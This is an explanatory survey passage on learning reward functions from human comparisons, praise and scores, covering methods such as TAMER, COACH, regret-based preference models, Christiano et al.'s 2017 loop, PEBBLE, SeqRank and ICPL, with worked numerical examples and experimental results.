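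The error-free version also uses linear programming to choose its questions. For each candidate pair, it computes the smallest and largest values of w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) over all the weights that fit the answers so far. If the smallest is negative and the largest positive, some of those weights favour one episode and some the other, so the answer will eliminate some of them. Among these contested pairs, EARS picks the one with the widest range. Da Silva and colleagues also asked about contested pairs, since each corner policy is the best under its own weights, but they needed a training run to produce each policy. For noisy answers, EARS instead looks for pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

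Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulators of pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 episodes saved at various stages of a policy's training, so a good score required distinguishing bad behaviour from mediocre, and good from excellent. With 1,000 error-free or 2,000 noisy comparisons, EARS generally did much better than asking a language model to write the reward function directly, except where that approach did well. It also needed far fewer comparisons than a neural reward model that learned from real episodes.

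These results somewhat overstate the method's performance. The true reward applies only to real episodes, so the researchers needed a substitute to score imagined ones, and they fitted it to the same 500 episodes they used for the test. A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model answer the comparisons after reading a description of the objective like one a careful person might write. On one of the insulin objectives, the rank correlation with the true reward was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function from the same description. On one of the traffic objectives, EARS did worse than direct prompting.

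No person has yet answered the questions that EARS generates. Many of the imagined episodes may be physically impossible, such as a strict lockdown with an infection rate that no real epidemic would produce. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such episodes sensibly.

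## Praise and criticism given during training (2008 onward)

A comparison needs two episodes, but a person watching a robot train often reacts to one thing at a time, by pressing a button for "good" or "bad" or giving the run a mark out of ten. This is less work than comparing episodes, but the feedback is harder to interpret. Suppose a delivery robot that has been circling a block turns towards the address, but by a long detour. "Good" could mean that the turn is valuable in itself, that it will help later, that it was the correct action, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does. A program that learns from the button has to assume one of these meanings.

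### Four readings of a "good"

The simplest approach is to treat the feedback h as the reward, R(s, a) = h, and train the agent to maximise its discounted sum. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment of this kind by Pilarski and colleagues, in which each button press was worth +0.5 or −0.5 and no press was worth 0. The agent learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback and did worse with inconsistent feedback.

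Adding up praise also creates the same loophole as the earlier example of a bonus for each step closer. If the trainer praises steps towards the address and ignores steps back, the robot earns the most praise by going back and forth. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that earlier research often found such cycles when programs treated human feedback as reward.

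**Long-run value.** Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, avoid the loophole by not adding up feedback at all. They assume that a trainer has already considered an action's consequences before praising it, so the agent doesn't have to. Their program fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction:

minimise Σ (Ĥ(sₜ, aₜ) − hₜ)², then choose a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

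This is the same as treating feedback as a reward with a discount factor of 0. In the example above, the robot drives straight to the address because a step forward has a higher predicted score than a step back. Zhang and colleagues interpret h as roughly Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy the trainer has in mind.

The first test was Tetris. After two games of training, the agent cleared about 66 lines in its third game, while the other methods in the comparison, which learned without a trainer, cleared at most 5. Some of those methods eventually became far better. A genetic algorithm that played at random for its first 500 games reached more than 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) applied the method to Atari Bowling with a neural network. After 15 minutes of feedback, all nine trainers' agents matched or beat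 the trainers' own average score.

**A label for the right action.** In policy shaping, a "good" means that the action was correct, and the trainer is right with probability C. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) stresses that the trainer judges the action and not the state it leads to. If Δ is the number of "good" labels for an action minus the number of "bad" ones, the probability that the action is correct is

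P_c(a) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The agent multiplies P_c, the probability based on the labels, by P_q(a), the probability its own experience gives the action, and rescales the products to sum to 1. With C = 0.8, three "good" labels and one "bad" give P_c = 94%. If experience alone gives this action a 30% chance and an unlabeled action 70%, the combined chance of this action is 45%. Only the count of labels matters, so a trainer can't express that one mistake is worse than another. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats these labels as direct statements about the policy, while Zhang and colleagues list the same method under feedback as reward. The first description fits the formula better, because the formula doesn't add up feedback over time.

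**Advantage over the current policy.** MacGlashan and colleagues assume that people judge an action against what the learner normally does. The matching quantity is the advantage,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the learner's current policy π, and V^π(s) is the expected return from following π straight away. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 10, 30 and 40. For a learner that nearly always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of +20. Once the middle action is a habit, its advantage is 0, and once the learner nearly always takes the best action, it is −10. The same action therefore earns praise, then silence, then criticism.

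Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback f to change the policy's parameters θ directly:

θ ← θ + α f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate. If f equals the advantage, this is on average a step up the gradient of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. COACH never estimates a reward function, so at the end it has a policy but no account of the objective.

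### Testing whether praise depends on the learner's past

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. They did not test this, but they recommended a model that can adapt as trainers' standards change. Others had seen trainers give less feedback over time, which could be due to rising standards or fatigue.

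MacGlashan and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two explanations. They hired people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without walking through green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog took a needlessly long route around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants saw examples of all three behaviors before they started. After each step the dog took, they set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

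Each person trained one dog for three episodes, and the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third it was always alright. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third episode, when all the participants were watching the same action in the same place:

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
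|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the step, while those who had seen an alright or good dog tended to punish it. The bad group differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant amount, but the alright and good groups did not differ significantly from each other. Fatigue can't explain this, since everyone had watched the same number of episodes.

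The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on past performance, but weak evidence that it equals the advantage. A dog that performed alright before and does so again has an advantage of zero, yet its trainers gave it the lowest average score. Perhaps they were also comparing its path with the route they had asked for, or losing patience with a dog that ignored them.

MacGlashan and colleagues then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, by giving it feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. The trainer was one of the researchers, and they report no statistics. However, one of TAMER's failures has a clear cause. They first gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and then rewarded it for moving forward when it saw a cylinder. When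 both objects were in view, the robot stayed still as intended, but it drove off after they rewarded it once for doing so.

Suppose the early burst of presses added up to 10 for staying, and moving forward had earned 4. TAMER treats a new score of 1 as evidence that staying is worth about 1, so it lowers its estimate for staying, which soon falls below the one for moving forward. In COACH, the same score makes staying more likely, as any positive feedback would. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

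Trainers also differ in how they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Loftin and colleagues in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, while others mostly punished. Silence therefore suggests a mistake if the trainer mostly rewards and approval if the trainer mostly punishes. Cederborg and colleagues found that changing the trainers' instructions could change what their silence meant.

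### Praise as a comparison with recent episodes

If people grade relative to recent performance, the numbers can mislead a program that takes them at face value. Suppose the evaluator's feedback on an episode is h = G(τ) − b, where G(τ) is its return and b is the average return of recent episodes:

| Return of the episode | Recent average | Feedback | Feedback plus recent average |
|---|---|---|---|
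| 5 | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | +1 | 9 |

The first two judgements contradict each other if they are read as rewards, because the same behaviour earns +2 and −3. A least-squares fit would give it −0.5. The judgements are consistent as comparisons, since the episode can be both better than 3 and worse than 8. The third row shows a worse problem, because a program that treats feedback as reward would prefer a mediocre episode from early in training, which earns +2, to a good one from later, which earns only +1.

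The observer doesn't need to know the recent average in points. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then

h = w·(φ(τ) − φ̄)

where φ̄ is the average of the features over recent episodes, which the program can measure. An exact number gives an equation for w. A bare "good" or "bad" works as a comparison between the episode and the recent average, so the logistic weight update from the previous section applies with Δφ = φ(τ) − φ̄.

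This requires guessing how far back the evaluator remembers. Suppose the learner gains 0.1 points per episode, and the evaluator compares each episode with the last 10, but the program assumes the last 50. The program's baseline is then 2 points too low, and so is its estimate of every return. While the learner improves steadily, this error doesn't affect how the episodes rank. When the learner levels off, the error disappears, and later episodes seem to improve by 2 points even though performance hasn't changed.

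Relative feedback would do no harm if the baseline stayed the same. Written out, the advantage is

A^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s)

which is the true reward plus a shaping term with V^π as the potential. An agent that maximised this sum for a fixed π would therefore find the right policy. The difficulty during training is that a learner tries different actions at different stages. The evaluator judges the early ones against a low baseline and the late ones against a high one, and the pooled feedback no longer corresponds to a single potential.

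### Scores for whole episodes

An evaluator can also score an episode after it ends. El Asri and colleagues introduced score-based inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. According to *Using Graph-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Identify Winning Strategies in Diplomacy Games* (2021), the expert scores the trajectories of players at every skill level instead of demonstrating the task, and the method allows for errors in the scores. The Diplomacy project used players' points after each conversation as the score, so it could learn from losers as well as winners.

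If a score is the return plus noise, and the reward is linear, the weights can be found by regressing scores on feature totals. Scores contain more information than comparisons. In the earlier example of a robot with a reward of 1 per delivery and −2 per collision, two correct comparisons left the ratio between the weights badly wrong, but two exact scores can determine both weights. Episode A, with 2 deliveries and 3 collisions, scores −4, and episode B, with 3 deliveries and 1 collision, scores 1. The only weights that fit both scores are (1, −2).

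But this works only if the evaluator keeps using the same scale. If the evaluator scores A at −4 and then scores B by how much better it was than A, B gets +5. The regression then gives weights of about (2.7, −3.1), so a collision seems to cancel 1.2 deliveries instead of 2. If asked to compare the two, the evaluator would prefer B to A on either scale.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, study scores with K levels, from 0 to K − 1. Each level i has its own weight vector, and the probability of that score is

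P(y = i) = exp(wᵢ·φ(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(τ))

The value of an episode is its expected score, Σᵢ i·P(y = i). After each episode, the algorithm fits the weights to all the scores so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected score plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as 1/√n after n episodes. Because φ describes the whole episode, the score can depend on things that no single step shows, such as whether the agent collected every coin before reaching the goal.

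Elahi and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as √N over N episodes, so the average shortfall tends to zero. The constant in this bound is very large because it contains a factor of e^(8B), where B limits the length of the weights. Raising B from 1 to 2 multiplies that factor by about 3,000. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical bonus with 10/√n. The proof also assumes that the scores determine all K weight vectors, but they cannot in this model, because adding the same vector to all K leaves every probability unchanged. Fixing one weight vector at zero would remove this ambiguity.

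They tested the algorithm in an 8 × 8 grid with three coins, a goal and a danger cell, using four or six score levels and 6,000 episodes. The agent learned the task, but more slowly when they replaced some of the scores with random ones. A program produced all the scores from fixed weights, so the experiments didn't include an evaluator whose standards rise.

### Returns or regret

The meaning of an answer is also uncertain when people choose between two clips. Instead of the reward summed inside each clip (its partial return), Knox and colleagues use regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip σ fall short of the best ones:

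regret(σ) = Σₜ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

V\* and Q\* are expected returns under an optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot is ten steps from the address on plain road. One clip shows it taking three steps towards the address, and another shows it taking three steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −3, so a model based on partial return gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The best possible total return from the start is 41. It is still 41 after three steps towards the address, so the first clip's regret is 0, but it is at most 35 after three steps away, so the second clip's regret is 6. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of being preferred.

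Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage. It differs from the advantage in COACH because its baseline is the best policy rather than the learner's current one. When a poor learner tries a slightly better action, that action has a positive advantage over the learner's own policy but still has regret. An evaluator who compares clips by regret would judge the same clips the same way at the start and end of training, provided she can recognise good decisions throughout.

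Knox and colleagues tested the two models on the delivery task. They taught people the rules and the points, let them drive the vehicle, and then showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 participants. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the vehicle's position more.

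The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person made. Regret is a better model than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well.

The difference mattered more for the learned rewards. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the partial-return model, and without that batch, the model produced policies worse than random driving. A drawback of the regret model is that it requires the optimal values for every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated these from a stored set of policies.

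*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the case where people's preferences follow regret but the program assumes they follow partial return. The program then learns something close to the optimal advantage and treats it as the reward. The optimal advantage, like the advantage of any fixed policy, is the true reward plus a shaping term, so using it exactly as the reward would leave the best actions the same as long as the environment doesn't change.

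### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Instead of fitting the model to people, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tries to change how people answer. The researchers taught everyone the true rewards of the delivery task and then varied what people saw, how they practised, or what the question asked:

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to partial return | Closer to regret |
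|---|---|---|---|
| Each clip's return or regret on the screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Practice at calculating it, same task | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Practice in one task, questions about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| A different question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

The on-screen display requires knowing the true reward, so it only shows that people can change how they answer. Practice is more realistic, but calculating regret and then learning a second task seems to have tired people out. Those who practised regret reported more trouble concentrating than those who practised partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because in the second task people without practice already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. This supports the earlier finding of Knox and colleagues.

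For the last intervention, the neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret question was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Both led to near-optimal learned behaviour more often than the neutral question did, but only the partial-return question changed the choices significantly.

More conformity didn't always produce a better reward. People who practised partial return in the original task followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than those from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the rewards that partial return can't distinguish. In the second task, practice in regret had no measurable effect on people's choices, but the learned rewards still improved. With ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

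A final experiment added tunnels that move the vehicle to a random exit, so that a good decision can have a bad result. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would take luck into account and favour the clip that ended in the better position. The answers moved significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. The question about better decision-making, written to encourage answers that fit the regret model, had no significant effect.

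## Reward models trained alongside the policy (2017 onward)

Most of the methods described so far need a short list of features or a task small enough to solve many times. These methods don't suit video games or walking robots, where the input is a screen of pixels or dozens of joint angles and a single training run can take millions of steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) replaced the features with a neural network, which they trained at the same time as the policy.

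### The loop

Their system has a policy and a reward model r̂, both of them neural networks. At the start, the policy acts at random. Three processes then run side by side, without waiting for each other:

1. The policy acts, r̂ gives every step a reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total.
2. A program cuts the recorded behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
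3. The reward model trains on the choices collected so far, and the policy uses the new version from then on.

The reward model fits the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the total predicted reward of each clip. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so a probability of P under the formula becomes 0.9P + 0.05. This limits the effect of a mistaken answer. Under the plain formula, an answer to which the model gives a one-in-a-million probability adds 13.8 to the loss, while with the correction no answer can add more than 3.0.

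The reward model averages the outputs of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the choices. To select pairs for comparison, the program draws ten times as many as it needs and shows the ones on which the three networks' predictions differ most.

Choices between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to every reward, so the program shifts r̂ to have a mean of zero. As the delivery robot showed, such a shift can be disastrous when episodes vary in length. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by never telling the agent that an episode has ended. A robot that falls over receives a penalty and carries on. Their own reason was that the end of an episode can reveal what the task is, and they wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance.

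The instructions told people to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. This wording favours the partial-return model over the regret model. But people didn't always comply. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even if the car was still ahead when the clip ended.

### How much feedback it took

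Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons covering less than 1% of the agent's experience. They collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. This was about a hundred times as many comparisons as in the earlier experiments of Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because people watched short clips instead of whole trajectories.

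On the eight robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 answers did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, the agent did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for actions that usually come before success. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task with a four-legged robot. There they were more useful, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

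The Atari results varied more. With 3,300 answers from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong. In Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a great deal but didn't reach its level. Agents trained on human answers usually did about as well as those trained on the program's answers, or slightly worse. In Qbert, an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, the human-trained agent beat the one trained on the game's score, since an agent driving at random rarely passes a car and so rarely scores. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

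The method also worked for tasks that had no existing reward function. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after the researchers judged 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

The program could also report the exact reward of each clip, which in principle contains more information than a choice. On the robot tasks, however, fitting r̂ to these rewards worked much worse than fitting it to choices, probably because the rewards vary widely in size, which makes regression difficult. In the Atari games, neither type of feedback was consistently better. Comparing clips also worked much better than comparing single frames, which would have required many more comparisons to get the same result.

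### When all the comparisons come from a beginner

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the resulting agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

A likely explanation is that a beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about what comes after a successful return. The same problem would arise with a delivery robot that has never reached the address. Comparisons between its early runs could teach a reward model to reward avoiding sheep, but a robot trained on that reward might just stay where it is.

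The solution is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), where T is the number of steps so far, so it had halved by step 2,000,000. The Atari version started with 500 comparisons and kept only the latest 3,000, so that early ones would not outweigh the rest.

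The early questions are also the hardest to answer. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, point out that a random policy visits few situations and does nothing coherent in them, so people have little to judge. One solution, used in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), is to have the agent first imitate an expert and then improve on the imitation, using a reward model trained on both preferences and demonstrations. The agent learned Montezuma's Revenge and other games that require a lot of exploration this way. But the method needs an expert who can do the task, which Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid.

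Their agent instead spends its first 10,000 steps exploring, before anyone answers a question. During this time its reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest of the states it has already visited. The agent earns more in states unlike any it has seen, so by the time the questions begin it has a varied collection of movements to show. Akrour and colleagues used a similar bonus for novelty, but they applied it throughout training.

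### When the reward changes under old experience

Many efficient reinforcement learning algorithms store each step the agent takes, along with its reward, and train on it repeatedly. When the reward and the policy are learned together, these stored rewards go out of date whenever r̂ changes, a problem the early methods didn't have.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short cut over five cells of brick or go round over eight cells of plain road. The reward model gives plain road −1 per cell throughout training. Early on, few comparisons have involved brick, and the model gives it −0.2 per cell. After more comparisons, it gives brick the correct −2. If half of the stored brick crossings have the old label and half the new one, the robot's estimate for brick settles at the average, −1.1. It values the short cut at −5.5 and the road at −8, so it continues to take the short cut. With correct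 labels, the short cut is worth −10, and the robot should go round.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn from fresh experience and then discard it. These algorithms can handle a changing reward but need far more experience. Lee and colleagues instead keep the experience and relabel it, recomputing the reward of every stored step each time r̂ changes. This takes some computing time but requires no new actions or answers. The stored comparisons don't need relabelling, because a person's choice between two clips doesn't depend on r̂. But if the person's standards rise during training, old answers can also become misleading, and relabelling the steps doesn't correct them.

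Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a program that answered questions without error. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Their version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also matched the algorithm trained on the true reward on six tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a door.

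On a four-legged walking task, they added the two ideas one at a time. Relabelling alone improved results significantly. Adding exploration before the first question made learning faster still and raised the final performance. This exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on relabelling.

When the researchers acted as evaluators, Hopper learned a backflip from 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017. A two-legged robot trained on the standard reward for walking achieved the maximum score by moving on one leg, but it walked on both after training with 200 human answers.

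### Choosing what to compare

The evidence is mixed on whether asking about the pairs on which the networks disagree works better than asking about random pairs. Christiano and colleagues found that it led to worse performance on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it helped on the four-legged task and made no difference on two simpler ones. Other researchers have looked for better ways to arrange the comparisons.

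In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) compared each new episode with random earlier ones. They replaced the neural network with a tree of yes-or-no tests, which is easier to read. For a jet aircraft, one test might be whether the altitude is below 50. The answers lead to a leaf, which holds the reward.

Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, developed the method for three simulated flying tasks. After each episode, the evaluator compares it with a few earlier ones chosen at random. The program then builds a tree as follows:

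1. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a return for every episode from the comparisons.
2. It divides each estimated return equally among the steps of the episode. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that end up in it.
3. It keeps adding the rule that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong.
4. It removes rules that don't earn their place, with a small penalty for each leaf.

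If one 20-step episode has an estimated return of 40 and another has −20, each step is worth 2 in the first episode and −1 in the second. A leaf with 5 steps from the first and 10 from the second gets the average of those values as its reward, (5 × 2 − 10 × 1) / 15 = 0.

Comparing each new episode with a random earlier one suits a policy that changes slowly, because comparing such a policy with its immediate predecessor reveals almost nothing, as the Fisher information showed. By episode 100, a random earlier episode is about 50 episodes old on average, so the behaviour usually differs more.

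The 2021 version began each update by growing the existing tree further. Bewley and colleagues found that this locked in poor early solutions. The rule at the top of a tree divides all later data, and if the tree is kept between updates, that rule may have been chosen using data from early in the policy's training. If the first ten flights all end in a crash, for example, the top rule may separate one type of crash from another, and rules added below it can't undo that division. Bewley and colleagues therefore discard the tree after every update and grow a new one from a single leaf. The rules still stabilize over time because each new episode changes the collection of comparisons less than the one before.

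Christiano and colleagues worried that the policy could get stuck in a similar way. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons before the policy started to learn, so that the policy wouldn't settle irreversibly into bad behaviour while the reward was still meaningless.

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports results for 1,000 comparisons over 200 episodes, or about five per episode. A program judged the comparisons. The table gives medians of ten runs, on a scale where 0 means the agent did as well as an agent with the true reward and 1 means it did no better than random flying.

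| Task | Neural network | Tree with the new way of choosing rules | Tree with the 2021 way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight path | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another jet | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Using a readable tree of about 20 leaves therefore reduces performance somewhat, though not by much on the two harder tasks. Both kinds of tree in the table grow from scratch after each episode, so the figures don't show how much that change contributed. On the first and third tasks, the trees with the new way of choosing rules predicted the evaluator's choices better than the neural networks did but produced worse pilots, so a reward model that fits the comparisons well can still be a poor guide for training.

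Performance held up with a quarter of the comparisons, and also when the evaluator's error rate rose to around 20%.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) introduces SeqRank, a method for getting more than one comparison out of each answer. It assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The evaluator compares each new clip with either the previous clip or the best one so far, depending on the version of the method.

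Suppose five clips have true scores of 2, 5, 1, 8 and 6, and the evaluator sees them in that order. Comparing neighbours takes four answers, which imply no others: 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 8 beats 1, and 8 beats 6. Comparing each clip with the best so far also takes four answers: 5 beats 2, 5 beats 1, 8 beats 5, and 8 beats 6. These imply that 8 also beats 2 and 1, so four answers give six pairs. For a long series of clips in random order, Hwang and colleagues prove that each answer gives an average of 1.39 pairs when the evaluator compares neighbours and 2 when she compares with the best so far.

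The answers yield the most pairs when every new clip is better than the last. Then N answers are enough to rank all N + 1 clips, which gives N(N + 1)/2 pairs, or 5,050 pairs from 100 answers. A steadily improving agent would come close to this if the program showed its clips in the order they were recorded. SeqRank draws clips at random from the agent's stored experience, so it doesn't benefit from the agent's progress.

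| | Separate pairs | New clip against the latest | New clip against the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairs per answer | 1 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Mean return, five walking and running tasks | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Mean success, six simulated arm tasks | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |
| Success, real arm placing a block | 34.4% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| User satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 |

Comparing with the best clip increased the mean return by 29%, but nearly two thirds of that gain came from one task, the four-legged walk. Thirty-five people also took part in trials on a running task. For the five who trained an agent from scratch with 200 answers each, comparing with the best clip led to 48% more reward than comparing separate pairs. Participants said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite.

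Why the method works is less clear. The additional pairs add no information about the order, since any reward that puts 8 above 5 and 5 above 2 also puts 8 above 2. Hwang and colleagues argue that more pairs allow more training steps for the reward model, so it fits the answers sooner. Comparing with the best clip may also help because good behaviour appears in every question, even while most of the agent's clips are bad.

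Transitivity also multiplies mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly prefers clip 1 to clip 5 in the example, the program concludes that clip 1 also beats clip 2. Later in the series, a clip that wins by mistake could be wrongly ranked above dozens of others. The theory behind SeqRank assumes that the evaluator never makes such mistakes.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds longer ranked lists than SeqRank, with about nine levels where SeqRank's had fewer than three on average. It uses binary search to place each new clip, which yields about 11 pairs per answer. The method clearly outperformed SeqRank in the paper's experiments, which used fixed collections of recorded behaviour.

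### Letting a language model rewrite the reward

These reward models all start from scratch, whereas *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a language model's prior knowledge. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and part of the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions as short programs. A separate agent trains on each function. A person then watches a video of each agent and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 receives the two corresponding functions, a record of how their components changed during training, and a summary of how the best functions of earlier rounds differed. It then writes six new functions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

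Picking the best and worst of six videos counts as about ten comparisons, so the whole process takes 49. Yu and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE and two related methods, which had up to 15,000 comparisons. They used a program as the evaluator at first and then repeated five of the tasks with volunteers. The table gives the best score from five attempts, and higher is better:

| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | 30 reward functions, no feedback | 49 comparisons by a program | 49 comparisons by people |
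|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Shadow hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that their method reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. But most of the advantage is present without preferences. With no feedback (third column), GPT-4's reward functions already beat the older methods on all five tasks. Feedback from a program improved the scores further, by about 40% for the Shadow hand and 5% for the Allegro hand. The researchers report that human feedback improved on no feedback in three of the five tasks. The human trials also used a newer model, GPT-4o, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

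Preferences had a clearer effect on making a simulated humanoid jump like a person, a task that is hard to put into code. Without feedback, the agents tended to lift one leg and push off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer rejected a robot that left the ground this way in favor of one that tried to jump with both legs but failed to take off. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Seventeen of twenty other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump produced without feedback.

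The method avoids stale experience because every agent starts from scratch with a fixed reward, but this means waiting several hours between rounds. As in da Silva's algorithm, the evaluator only judges agents that have finished training on the wrong reward. She also has to be able to judge the task from a video. Yu and colleagues left a robot dog out of the human trials because viewers couldn't tell whether it was following its commands.

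### Keeping a reward model current for a language model

The standard way to train a language model from preferences differs from the 2017 loop in that the reward model is fixed before the language model trains against it. People compare pairs of answers written by an early version of the language model, and the reward model is trained on their choices. This procedure resembles the experiment in which all the comparisons were made at the start.

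Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse how a reward model fails as the policy changes. The reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, so it is fitted to give the best approximation for the answers in its training data. Once the language model writes different answers, another approximation would be better. More comparisons of the old answers don't help, and Ackermann and colleagues show that training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers levels off or falls.

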